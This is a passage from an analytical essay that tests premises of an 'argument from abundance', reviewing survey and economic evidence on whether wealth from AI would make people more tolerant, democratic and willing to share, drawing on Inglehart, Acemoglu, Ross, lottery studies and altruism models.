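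The *scarcity hypothesis* is that people give most weight to whatever they need most urgently. Nearly everyone wants freedom and a say in decisions, but someone who has gone hungry will put food and safety first. Her granddaughter, who has never missed a meal, is more likely to care about free speech, interesting work or a beautiful city. Inglehart compares this to diminishing marginal utility. The argument from abundance therefore uses the same idea twice, to claim that extra wealth stops mattering and that people then turn to better things.

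The *socialisation hypothesis* is that people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. If so, a society's values shift mainly because the young replace the old. Inglehart expects the first voters who grew up in prosperity to appear 15 or 20 years after it begins.

In this theory, income affects tolerance only through *existential security*, the feeling that one can take survival for granted. Welfare states, like growth, create that feeling, and a rich country without a safety net may fail to. Once everybody takes survival for granted, more wealth should have no further effect, so a hundredfold rise in output need not make Swedes more tolerant. The theory predicts the biggest changes in poor countries, provided the wealth reaches them.

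### The four-item question

Inglehart called the older priorities *materialist* and the newer ones *postmaterialist*. To tell them apart, interviewers ask people to choose the most important, and then the next most important, of four goals for their country over the next ten or fifteen years. Two are materialist (keeping order and fighting rising prices), and two are postmaterialist (giving people more say in government and protecting free speech). GESIS's *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)* gives the wording of the question.

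*The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* explains that researchers class anyone who picks both materialist goals, in either order, as a materialist. Anyone who picks both postmaterialist goals is a postmaterialist, and everyone else is mixed. Four of the six possible pairs are mixed, so if people answered at random, one-sixth would be classed as materialist, one-sixth as postmaterialist and two-thirds as mixed.

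Inglehart often reports the ratio of materialists to postmaterialists and leaves out the mixed group, who chose one goal of each kind. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that nearly everyone is a materialist. A ratio of 12 to 1 could describe a country with 48 per cent materialists, 4 per cent postmaterialists and 48 per cent mixed.

None of the four goals is about tolerance, and a person can put order first and still be kind to their gay neighbour. The question is relevant to premise 5 only because postmaterialists tend to give tolerant answers to other questions.

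### Broader measures

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, asks a much wider range of questions in many countries. Inglehart and Wayne Baker took each country's average answers and used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together across countries. They found two main dimensions. One runs from *traditional* values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to *secular-rational* ones. The other runs from *survival* values to *self-expression* values, and Inglehart links it to the move from factory work to a service economy.

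The self-expression dimension includes much of what people mean by tolerance. A country's position on it correlates at 0.86 with rejecting the view that men make better political leaders, 0.81 with accepting foreigners, homosexuals and people with AIDS as neighbours, and 0.78 with thinking homosexuality can be justified. But the dimension also includes life satisfaction (0.84), happiness (0.79) and good health (0.73), all of which richer people tend to report however tolerant they are. Some of the link between income and self-expression therefore comes from these items rather than from tolerance.

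Inglehart's collaborator Christian Welzel later built an index without those items. QoG Institute's *Emancipative Values Index* lists its 12 questions, which cover four areas:

| Area | What the three questions are about |
|---|---|
| Reproductive choice | Accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality |
| Gender equality | Women's equal access to education, jobs and power |
| People's voice | Free speech, and a say in national affairs and in local and workplace ones |
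| Personal autonomy | Valuing independence and imagination in children, and not valuing obedience |

The index runs from 0, for the least emancipative answer to every question, to 1, for the most emancipative. In *Freedom Rising*, Welzel argues that it improves on self-expression values and is not specifically Western. The second claim is doubtful because the 12 answers correlate with one another differently from country to country, so a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in Japan as in Brazil. The three questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality seem to measure the same thing everywhere, which makes them the most trustworthy part of the index for comparing countries.

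The index measures whether people let others live as they choose. It has no questions about foreigners, the poor or animals, so someone could get the maximum score of 1 and care nothing about them. A high score is not enough to support premise 7, which concerns decent treatment of those who have no power to demand it.

### Generations, incomes and attitudes

Across Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over. Among people under 25, there were slightly more postmaterialists. If this gap existed only because people become more materialist as they age, it would not help predict how values will change.

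Inglehart followed each generation through surveys taken between 1970 and 2006. None became more materialist, and most became slightly more postmaterialist. Whole countries also became more postmaterialist as the oldest generations died. In the early 1970s, western Europe had four materialists for every postmaterialist, but by 2006 postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists. Over the same period, the United States went from three materialists for every postmaterialist to two postmaterialists for every materialist.

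A comparison with poorer countries supports his reading. In low-income countries that had seen little growth for five decades, young and old were about equally likely to hold traditional values. If ageing caused the gaps between generations, they should appear in these countries too.

Across countries, postmaterialism had a correlation of 0.64 with national income per person. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while in Sweden postmaterialists led by 5 to 1. Income accounts statistically for about two-fifths of the differences between countries (0.64 squared is 0.41), but the correlation doesn't show how much of that is cause and effect.

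Attitudes to women and homosexuality also changed. In five western European countries, the share of people who agreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce fell from 34 per cent in 1990 to 20 per cent in 2006. The share who thought homosexuality could never be justified fell from 44 per cent in 1981 to 21 per cent in 2006.

That second fall is too big for generational replacement alone to explain. In 1981, 34 per cent of people aged 18 to 24, the most tolerant age group, thought homosexuality was never justifiable, as did 75 per cent of those aged 65 or over. If no adult had changed their mind after 1981, at least a third of people over 43 would still have held that view in 2006. People over 43 were more than half of all adults by then, so they would have contributed at least 17 of the 21 points, and almost nobody younger could have shared their view. It is much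 more likely that many older people changed their minds, which the socialisation hypothesis does not predict.

Income growth does not fit the timing very well either. Inglehart himself says that most western Europeans saw little or no rise in real income in the two decades before 2006, because inequality grew. Disapproval of homosexuality halved in roughly those years. Part of the fall may be a delayed effect of post-war prosperity, as people born in the 1920s died and people born in the 1960s grew up. The rest probably came more from campaigns, changes in the law and people learning that they had gay friends and relatives.

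### Growth in youth and zero-sum thinking

Rudolf and Florence expect tolerance for a different reason than Inglehart does, which is that growth makes fighting over shares less worthwhile. The anthropologist George Foster noticed the reverse in rural Mexico in the 1960s, where villagers believed that one family's gain had to be another's loss. He called this an "image of limited good", and economists now call it *zero-sum thinking*.

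Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, measured zero-sum thinking, the belief that gains for some come at the expense of others, in about 20,400 Americans. They asked about four cases: citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade with each other, ethnic groups, and rich and poor. Answers to the four questions were positively correlated, so they combined them into an index from 0 to 1.

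Older Americans were less zero-sum in their thinking than younger ones. They had also grown up in better times. The incomes of the poorer half of Americans rose by 12 to 88 per cent per decade before 1970, but afterwards the change per decade ranged from a 5 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. With data from only one country, though, we can't separate the effect of growing up in a boom from the effect of being old.

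To separate them, the researchers used the World Values Survey, which has a single question on zero-sum thinking. They compared people born in different years in the same country, adjusting for age and for anything that affected everyone born in a given year. People whose country had grown faster during their first 20 years showed less zero-sum thinking as adults. The estimated slope was −0.372 (standard error 0.099), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

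But the effect is small. Suppose one child grows up with annual growth of 1 per cent and another with 6 per cent. After 20 years, the first child's country is about 1.2 times as rich as it was at the start, and the second child's about 3.2 times. The slope predicts that the second child will score about 0.019 lower on the 0 to 1 scale, or about two points out of 100. If growth reached 30 per cent a year, far outside anything in the data, and the straight line still held, the difference from 2 per cent growth would be about ten points.

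The views of zero-sum thinkers are a bigger difficulty for the argument from abundance. They want tighter limits on immigration, which fits the idea that growth makes people more open. But they are also more likely to support taxing the rich, universal health care, and affirmative action for women and African Americans. In many other countries, too, they favour both redistribution and restrictions on immigration. So people who grow up in a boom may be more open to immigration but less supportive of redistribution. That would support premise 5 and weaken the case for premise 4, which says that almost everyone receives enough.

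Chinoy and colleagues also found less zero-sum thinking in people whose families had moved up. Their index of zero-sum thinking was about 0.02 lower for each step a household had risen above the parents' household on a five-step scale from "far below average" to "far above average". That scale measures income relative to other families, and abundance cannot move every family above the average. If rising past other families is what reduces zero-sum thinking, the effect will not reach everybody, however rich they all become.

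The two theories also make different predictions about a very rich world that has stopped growing, as physical limits would eventually require. On Inglehart's account, children there would feel secure and share their parents' values. If growth itself makes people less zero-sum, those children might be as zero-sum as their great-great-grandparents were.

### Inflation, jobs and schooling

Critics of Inglehart argue that answers to the four-item question reflect the state of the economy on the day of the interview. *Fighting rising prices* is one of the four goals, so more people will choose it when prices are rising. The question has no goal about jobs, so someone who fears unemployment while prices are stable may choose free speech instead and score as more postmaterialist, even though their worry is economic.

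*Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, a study of the European surveys, found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's postmaterialism scores later in life. The only economic conditions that affected scores were those at the time of the interview. Younger people scored higher because they had more education.

Inglehart accepts that inflation moves the scores, but replies that bad times lower every generation's scores and all of them recover, while the gap between generations persists. That is a good answer on inflation, because rising prices affect people of all ages at the same time. It does not answer the point about education. Most people finish their education when young and keep it for life, so a gap caused by schooling would persist just as a gap caused by childhood security would.

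The youngest generations provide a partial test of whether education alone explains postmaterialist values. If it did, West Europeans born between 1966 and 1985 should have been more postmaterialist than those born in the two decades before them, because they had more schooling. They were slightly less so, which Inglehart attributes to the youth unemployment and welfare cuts they grew up with. Their scores could also be low because security makes people more postmaterialist only up to a point, which the scarcity hypothesis implies anyway.

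How much the dispute matters depends on what abundance would bring. Wealth pays for schools, so education can be one of the ways wealth changes values. But that effect would depend on people continuing their schooling, and they might not bother if they no longer needed qualifications.

### Income and democracy

Data on democracy go back further than data on tolerance, and democracy matters to the argument from abundance because Shulman's optimism about sharing depends on voters. Across countries, higher income is strongly correlated with democracy. In the 1990s, income per person accounted for about a third of the variation in democracy across 147 countries.

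Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tested whether the pattern holds within countries. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two also differ in their colonial past, religion and much else. So the economists compared each country with itself over time, checking, for example, whether Colombia becomes more democratic, relative to the general trend, as it becomes richer. This method, called *country fixed effects*, removes the influence of anything about a country that stays constant.

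Removing those influences nearly eliminated the link. On a democracy score from 0 to 1, the estimated five-year effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income fell from 0.072 to 0.010. The long-run effect, which allows for the way democracy builds on itself, fell from 0.245 to 0.016. For a hundredfold rise in income, the comparison between countries implies a long-run increase of 1.13, more than the entire distance from dictatorship to full democracy, while the comparison within countries implies 0.07.

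The five-year estimate has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, just enough to include the original 0.072. The result is clearer in a simpler calculation that does not adjust for past democracy, where the effect falls from 0.233 to 0.054 and the margin of error excludes the higher figure. Results were similar over a century for 37 countries. The economists also tried to isolate income changes unrelated to politics, using past savings rates and the incomes of trading partners, and again found no effect on democracy.

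"Income and Democracy" (Acemoglu et al., 2008) finds that income and democracy rose together over 500 years. It suggests that countries took different paths at a few turning points, such as colonisation, and that some of those paths led to both wealth and free institutions. Another possibility it acknowledges is that higher income promotes democracy, but over centuries. If so, abundance would help democracy too slowly to protect anyone who loses their job in the next few decades.

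Several economists dispute the result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to make the effect of income look insignificant, and that a small change in the estimation reveals a strong effect. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* finds that income does matter, but that its effect differs between former colonies and other countries, and among former colonies with different early institutions. Estimates that try to correct for bias in the method range from an economically important effect to a much smaller one that is sometimes indistinguishable from zero.

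The disagreement matters for premise 5 because, if income reliably made countries democratic, economists should be able to see the effect without arguing about the estimation method. And if a country's history determines whether wealth makes it freer, the average effect across all countries is a poor guide to what abundance would do in any one of them.

### Countries moving apart

Countries' values have moved further apart, though they should have become more alike if wealth spreads and brings tolerance with it. The World Values Survey covered 76 countries at least twice between 1981 and 2022, interviewing about 406,000 people in all. Countries' average answers diverged on 27 of the 40 questions about values that were asked in every wave. They diverged most on tolerance, where the standard deviation between countries grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent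 for prostitution and 61 per cent for euthanasia.

| Question | Place | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in a child | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled between 2000 and about 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000, so they make an unusually clean comparison. Acceptance of homosexuality rose by about half in each, relative to where it started. The gap between them also widened by half, which looks bad for the theory that richer societies become more tolerant, but Hong Kong may have started later.

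We would also expect the spread to grow at the start of a change that reaches some countries before others. When nearly everybody disapproves of something, countries can't differ much. They move apart when the first ones start to change, and may converge again when the last ones catch up. The divergence was clearest up to the survey's fifth wave and has levelled off since.

Still, some countries moved in opposite directions. Pakistanis came to value obedience in children more, while Australians came to value it much less. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa stayed about the same, while South Americans, who are not especially rich, became more liberal along with Europeans and North Americans. Countries with a similar religious make-up hold similar values even when their incomes differ. Richer countries in Europe have more distinctive values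 than poorer ones. The data show no such link in Asia or Africa, but that result is less certain because they cover fewer countries there.

China is the largest test. Inglehart wrote in 2008 that China, then growing at about 10 per cent a year, was still in the phase of rising materialism and would eventually raise a generation that took survival for granted. IHSN's *Aims of respondent* (2023) gives the first choices of 3,036 people in the survey's seventh wave, after four decades of fast growth. Forty-four per cent chose order, 34 per cent fighting rising prices, 15 per cent more say in government and 5 per cent free speech. People in China may be careful about what they tell an interviewer, and most respondents grew up poor. The result neither confirms nor rules out Inglehart's prediction, which is a weakness in a theory that allows such long delays.

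The seventh wave is the latest with worldwide results. Fieldwork for the eighth started in January 2024 and runs until the end of 2026, with the European Values Study (2023) sharing the work in Europe this year. A few countries have reported early. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis found more interest in politics in Greece in 2025 than in the previous wave, but one country's answers aren't enough to tell whether wealth changes values.

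*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of everyday behaviour and found that these norms had generally become more permissive. People can become more relaxed about how a stranger behaves on a bus without changing their views on sex, religion and obedience, on which societies have diverged.

### How much of the link is causal

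Wealth probably makes people somewhat more tolerant. The best evidence is that young and old people differ in tolerance in countries that grew rich but hardly differ in countries that stayed poor, and that people who lived through faster economic growth as children think in less zero-sum terms as adults than others from the same country. Both findings would be hard to explain if tolerance merely happened to accompany wealth.

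The effect of income on tolerance is much smaller than the contrast between Sweden and Pakistan suggests. National income accounts for about two-fifths of the differences between countries in postmaterialism, and a good part of that must come from history, religion and institutions that influenced both income and values. For democracy, comparing each country with itself over time removes more than nine-tenths of the estimate of income's long-run effect. Nobody has an equally careful figure for tolerance, but well under half of its association with income looks causal, and the share may be close to zero in some regions.

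The effect also tends to level off. Most of the gain in tolerance seems to come when people stop worrying about survival, so abundance would make the most difference to those who still worry about it. They include everyone in extreme poverty and many more people who could lose everything to an illness or a bad harvest. If AI's wealth reached them, their grandchildren might well become more tolerant. In countries that are already rich and secure, neither the surveys nor the theory gives much reason to expect a hundred times more wealth to make people much more tolerant.

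Even where the effect is strong, it would come late. Suppose abundance arrived in 2040 and people's values depended mainly on their youth. The first people to grow up with it would turn 20 in 2060 and 60 in 2100. Many people are at the height of their power and wealth at about 60, so until 2100 most of the people deciding how to share the wealth would have formed their values under scarcity. If AI also lengthened their lives, they would keep making those decisions for longer.

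## Testing whether that link survives the end of paid work

Every society in the values surveys still depends on human workers. As these societies grew rich, people also stayed in school longer, moved to cities, took skilled jobs, and formed unions and campaigns. Premise 6 of the argument from abundance is that wealth from AI will make people more tolerant, as earlier wealth did. AI would bring the wealth without the jobs, so the premise depends on which of these changes altered people's values.

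| What came with getting rich | How it could make people more tolerant | What would remain if AI did nearly all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Security | People who take survival for granted have less to fear from outsiders and dissent | All of it, if everyone has a reliable income |
| Education | Schooling introduces people to other ideas and ways of life | Perhaps most of it, though nobody would study to get a job |
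| Urban and skilled work | Workers meet strangers and get used to making their own decisions | City life, but not the jobs |
| Organised groups | Workers, women and minorities press for rights, and can stop work to get them | Votes, protest and persuasion, but not strikes |

No country has stopped needing workers yet. The closest evidence comes from countries and people who received money without working for it, and from rich countries where work became less secure.

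### Oil money and democracy

Oil gives a country a large income that few of its people work to produce. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a *rentier state*. In a widely used definition, a few people generate the wealth, everyone else distributes or uses it, and foreigners pay for it. Except for the foreign payments, this definition also describes an economy run by AI fairly well.

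Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make them less democratic. He tested three explanations. Under the *rentier effect*, a government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. Under the *repression effect*, it can pay for more police and soldiers. Under the *modernisation effect*, growth from oil fails to bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy. If the modernisation effect is real, wealth alone is not enough to produce democracy, which would seriously weaken premise 6.

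In 2011 two other political scientists, Haber and Menaldo, used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time, and found no sign that oil harms democracy. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2012) and found that this was correct only up to the 1970s, and that the harm has been pronounced since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments across the developing world took over oil industries that foreign companies had run, and oil prices soared. Ross writes in *The Oil Curse* that oil-rich countries looked much like others before this change but are now 50 per cent more likely to have autocratic rulers.

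The timing suggests that oil money does damage when it goes straight to the government. That is awkward for optimists, because a public wealth fund or a tax on a few AI companies would also give governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. A fund that had to pay citizens directly would be safer than one that ministers could spend as they liked.

If oil money keeps rulers in power, they should lose some of that power when the money runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Democracy was spreading worldwide for much of this period, so the count alone is weak evidence. But after 15 years their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100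 relative to the general trend among the 36, with no such rise before the peak. Government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of national income within a decade, while pro-democracy protests grew and elections became more competitive. Rulers seem to have given way once they had less money to spend on keeping people quiet. The countries still remained much less democratic than those without oil.

Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that researchers also mean different things when they say oil does harm. Some mean that it makes countries less democratic, and others mean that it keeps existing dictatorships in power longer. If only the second is true, AI wealth would not endanger established democracies, but it could make today's dictatorships very hard to remove.

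Norway fits that more hopeful reading. In 1995 its fuel exports came to about 13 per cent of national income, compared with 19 per cent in Venezuela and 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia. It was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. This is evidence that a democracy can survive sudden wealth, but because Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, it doesn't show that one can survive the end of paid work.

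### Women's work in oil states

Ross's study of women in oil states, *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), comes closer to separating the effects of work from those of wealth. He uses South Korea as his example of what work can do. Ninety per cent of Korean women could not read in 1930. From the 1960s, export factories hired women in large numbers, mainly because their wages were low, and by 1975 industries that employed mostly women produced 70 per cent of the country's export earnings. In the 1970s these workers began to organise for better conditions and equal treatment. Women's groups won an equal employment law in 1987, changes to family law in 1989, and a 30 per cent quota on parties' national lists of candidates in 2000.

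Oil can prevent this sequence from starting. Oil money raises the value of the currency, so imports become cheap and the factories that would have hired women close. Construction and other local trades grow, but in many countries they hire only men. Husbands then earn more and the government gives households more, so fewer wives look for jobs.

Ross compared 169 countries and found that those with more oil income per person had fewer women in paid work, parliament and government, after allowing for national income. An extra $1,280 of oil income per person was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in women's share of parliamentary seats, which averaged about 15 per cent. In the Middle East, women held 3 per cent of seats in oil-rich countries and 9 per cent in the region's other countries.

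Oil did not seem to hold back girls' schooling. Middle Eastern countries had very low rates of female education in 1970 and have caught up unusually well since, but women's progress in jobs and government has been much slower. So money and education together did not bring women political influence nearly as fast as factory work did in South Korea.

Groh and Rothschild (2012), in *Oil, Islam, Women, and Geography*, re-examined Ross's data and found no good evidence that oil income reduces women's employment in the way he describes. They think the data are at least as consistent with an important role for Islam. Another limitation is that Ross measured how much power women had, not how tolerant people were.

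Unlike oil, AI would take men's jobs as well as women's. People could find elsewhere some of what factory work gave women, such as friends outside the family and practice in organising. But Ross also argues that a government has to take notice of people whom the economy needs. AI would remove that pressure for everyone.

### Lottery winners' politics

Lotteries give money to individuals while the society around them stays the same. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern US state between 1983 and 2000. Larger wins made people more hostile to inheritance taxes and slightly more hostile to redistribution, but barely changed their broader views on inequality and the role of government.

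*Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) uses a British survey that interviewed the same people every year. Among people who had not supported the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18 per cent of those who had won more than £500 in a lottery switched to them, compared with 13 per cent of non-winners. Winners were also more likely to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. But there were only 541 wins above £500, the researchers did not know how many tickets anyone had bought, and it is hard to believe that a few hundred pounds would change many people's politics.

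The best evidence comes from the Swedish lottery survey that found lasting gains in life satisfaction. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) used its 3,362 replies to study political views. Winners of large prizes were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. Their views on redistribution in general, immigration, gender equality, trust in other people and the morality of various behaviours showed no reliable change.

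These null results are fairly precise. For each $100,000 won, the data are consistent with openness to immigrants rising by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. But $100,000 spread over 20 years is only about $6,000 a year, so the study can't rule out a larger effect from much greater wealth.

Poorer people's views were just as stable in the American trial that paid $1,000 a month for three years. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no change in political participation, trust in government or support for democracy, and little change in political preferences. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes one small gain in tolerance, with recipients feeling about two points warmer towards other racial groups on a scale of 0 to 100. They felt about two points warmer towards their own group too, so the researchers suspect the money had simply put them in a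 better mood.

All of this evidence is about adults, whose views had mostly formed before they got the money. Inglehart's theory predicts little change in such people, and even less among Swedes, who have a strong welfare state whether they win or not. The lottery studies therefore don't refute the idea that growing up in security makes people more tolerant. But they are evidence against the hope that the first generation to receive AI's wealth will quickly become more generous, and they suggest that its richest members will resist taxes on what they own.

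### Insecurity in rich democracies

If security makes people more tolerant, losing it should make them less so. Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris argue in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (2017) that this has already happened in rich countries. They use the term *authoritarian reflex* for the way frightened people unite behind a strong leader, reject outsiders and insist on conformity.

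Surveys in 32 European countries suggest that culture matters more than income in explaining why some people vote for xenophobic parties and others do not. Only one of five economic measures, whether a person had a job, predicted support for these parties, while all five measures of cultural attitudes did. *Cultural Backlash* (Norris and Inglehart, 2018) develops this into a theory of how the divide between social liberals and conservatives turns into support for authoritarian populists.

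Inglehart and Norris also ask why these parties win so many more votes than they did a generation ago, and they blame insecurity, along with high immigration. Rich economies kept growing, but most of the gains went to people at the top, and many workers had stagnant or falling pay and less secure jobs. The Danish People's Party won 7 per cent of the vote in 2004, before the financial crisis, and 27 per cent in 2014. In Germany the Nazis won under 3 per cent in 1928 and 44 per cent in 1933, after the Depression began.

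This part of the argument is weaker. Inglehart and Norris call their conclusions tentative because they lack the data to trace votes for xenophobic parties generation by generation. Acceptance of homosexuality rose sharply in western Europe while many people's incomes stood still, so insecurity did not reverse every kind of tolerance. In Sweden, which they praise for its low inequality and generous welfare state, an anti-immigration party won about a fifth of the vote in 2022.

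They also think that postmaterialist values helped cause the reaction. As younger voters turned to the environment and personal freedom, politics became less about pay and taxes, and many working-class voters moved to the right. The coalition that had built the welfare states broke up. One measure of that coalition's strength is the gap between the percentages of working-class and middle-class voters who back left-wing parties. In Sweden that gap fell from about 50 points in 1948 to 26 in 1990. If abundance spreads the same values, it could weaken political support for sharing when people most need it.

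### Inglehart's warning about AI

Inglehart did not expect the shift towards tolerance to continue automatically in what he called artificial intelligence society. In the 2017 article, he and Norris explain that cheap factory products could sell alongside good ones, but software costs almost nothing to copy, so buyers have no reason to choose anything but the best. Most of the rewards therefore go to very few people, while workers whom machines can replace lose their bargaining power. Without government action, Inglehart and Norris expect a small minority to control the economy while most people have precarious jobs as waiters, gardeners and nannies.

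Inglehart continued with the subject in his book *Cultural Evolution* (2018), which follows the knowledge society into the age of AI, as López-Narbona (2018) notes in a review. He attributes the authoritarian reflex to steeply rising inequality rather than real scarcity, since rich countries have plenty and are still getting richer. He thinks democracy's long-term spread could resume if inequality fell, and sees no need to panic. Four years later, however, Andersen and colleagues wrote that democratic forces were in retreat in most of the world.

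Suppose everyone had a guaranteed $140,000 a year while a few owners had billions of times as much. If insecurity causes the authoritarian reflex, the guarantee should prevent it, but if people react to the gap itself, this world could still turn authoritarian. Pay and job security declined for many people in the same decades that inequality rose, so we can't separate these causes using the history that Inglehart and Norris describe.

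Evidence on how AI is changing political attitudes is still scarce. *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* reports a poll of more than 2,000 American adults by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation. Seventy-five per cent wanted adults without disabilities to work, or look for work, to qualify for welfare benefits. The cash trial found some evidence that recipients came to see work as *more* important. If people keep this attitude after the jobs have gone, they may vote against the payments that would make them secure. Public ownership may be easier to defend than welfare, since most Americans in the July 2026 poll supported taking half the stock of the leading AI companies. This may be because people see a dividend as their own property rather than something they have to earn.

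### Why past moral progress may not continue

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the moral progress of the last few centuries is a reason to expect more. They accept that the world has broadly moved towards liberal democratic values and that views on slavery, democracy and women have improved, but they warn that people who grew up with modern values will naturally think those values better than older ones. They give three possible explanations for the change, none of which implies that it will continue after AI.

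One possibility is that liberal values spread in a single wave that could easily have gone differently. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. If liberal values spread through military and economic victories, victories by countries with other values could replace them.

Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, perhaps by helping societies prosper. South Korea's growth, for example, depended on giving women jobs, which then gave them influence. Liberal values would lose that advantage once human labour had no economic value.

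A third possibility is that people and countries conformed because it benefited them, by making trade easier and war less likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, so outward conformity can become sincere belief. But a country whose machines made everything it needed would have less reason to please its trading partners.

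Moorhouse and MacAskill add that much past progress came from mistreated groups who argued, protested, went on strike and built movements for themselves. Animals and some digital minds could not use any of these methods.

### The reply that security is what matters

An optimist can answer that security makes people tolerant, and that work was only the usual way to get it. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't include this possibility among their three explanations. Welfare states provide security without work, and Inglehart credits them with much of the change in values after 1945. Students led the protests of 1968, though most of them had no job to strike from. Gay people won legal equality without special power over the economy. If everyone were sure of a good income for life, children might grow up more secure than any generation before them.

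This reply explains the lottery studies well, since they mostly cover adults who were already secure, and also the backlash in rich countries, where security fell. It is less convincing for the oil states, since several Gulf monarchies have supported their citizens generously for decades without becoming democracies. One answer, from *Cultural Evolution*, is that security takes a long time to have its effects, a delay that also makes Inglehart's theory hard to test. A better answer is that citizens whose income depends on a ruler's goodwill are not secure, even if they are comfortable.

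People without jobs will feel secure only once somebody reliably pays them, so the optimist can't claim that their tolerance will bring about the sharing. The owners would be secure from the start, and on Inglehart's theory they should be tolerant, but they could tolerate other people's lives without wanting to pay for them. The Swedish lottery winners turned against taxes on wealth, and Inglehart found that left-wing postmaterialists had only a faint interest in redistribution. Countries that already have elections and a strong welfare state could keep both as AI takes over the work. In other countries, the owners would have to want to share before most people had gained any security from it.

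## Judging whether surplus wealth would be spent on others

Once machines did nearly all the work, owners would share their wealth mainly because voters made them or because they wanted to. Some optimists expect them to share willingly, again because of diminishing returns. They argue that a person can use only so many houses but can usually find somebody else to help, so people who became rich enough would spend most of their money on others.

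### The formula

Moorhouse and MacAskill write the idea as a formula. With one number added for how much the person cares, their benefit is

U = f(x) + a·y,

where *x* is what they spend on themselves, *y* is what they spend on others, and *a* is the value they place on each dollar spent on others. The function *f* flattens out, so each extra dollar on themselves benefits them less. The second term never flattens, so the millionth dollar given away counts as much as the first.

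Suppose *f* is the logarithm, ln *x*, and *a* is one millionth per dollar. An extra dollar that the person spends on themselves is then worth 1/*x*, which is more than one millionth as long as *x* is below $1 million. The person therefore keeps the first $1 million and spends the rest on others. Someone with $500,000 gives nothing, someone with $2 million gives half, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.9 per cent.

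Caring less about others only raises the amount a person keeps. If *a* were a hundred times smaller, the person would keep the first $100 million, but would still give away 90 per cent of $1 billion and 99.99 per cent of $1 trillion. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is a good argument that a larger share of resources will go to other people in future, but not that most resources will.

The value of *a* in the example implies only modest altruism, since it means caring about a benefit to a stranger on today's average income about 1.4 per cent as much as one's own.

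But the second term stays linear only while there are more people who need the money just as much, and abundance would change that. In the earlier case, output rises a hundredfold and one person in a hundred owns all of it, so each owner gets $140 million a year and the other 99 people get nothing. Suppose that owners care about each of those people a thousandth as much as themselves, and that everyone's benefit grows with the logarithm of their income. An owner would then keep about $127 million and give each of the others about $127,000. The gifts would total only 9 per cent of the owner's income, but they would leave everybody else with about nine times today's average income.

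So a very weak concern for others could be enough to satisfy premise 4, which says that almost everyone receives enough. But it would not make the rich spend most of their wealth on other people. They would do that only if they also wanted something they could keep spending on after everyone alive is comfortable, such as creating ever more happy lives.

### Patient altruists

*Why might the future be good?* (Paul Christiano, 2013) describes two ways a good future could come about. In the first, people want the best for themselves and bargain with one another, which produces a good world to live in. In the second, some altruistic people use their influence to make the world good. The first is close to the usual argument from abundance. Anyone who accepts it should try to keep markets and governments working well, while anyone who accepts the second should care more about what future people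 value and how much power altruists have.

Christiano thinks the second picture matters more. He argues that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such, although many people expect competition to strip away kindness over time. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves would both start by gathering resources.

He gives two reasons why this has not happened before. Animals, including people, rarely plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them drives that work in the short term. Values also get lost between generations, because children don't copy their parents and a foundation's new staff bring their own views. Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles if people could build successors that planned far ahead and kept their makers' values.

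Christiano thinks selection would then favour patience. Patient investors save more, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and patient political groups try to shape what government will look like in a hundred years. Suppose everyone earns a 5 per cent return, but patient people spend 1 per cent of their wealth each year and everyone else spends 4 per cent. If patient people start with 1 per cent of all wealth, they will own about 16 per cent after a century and 78 per cent after two.

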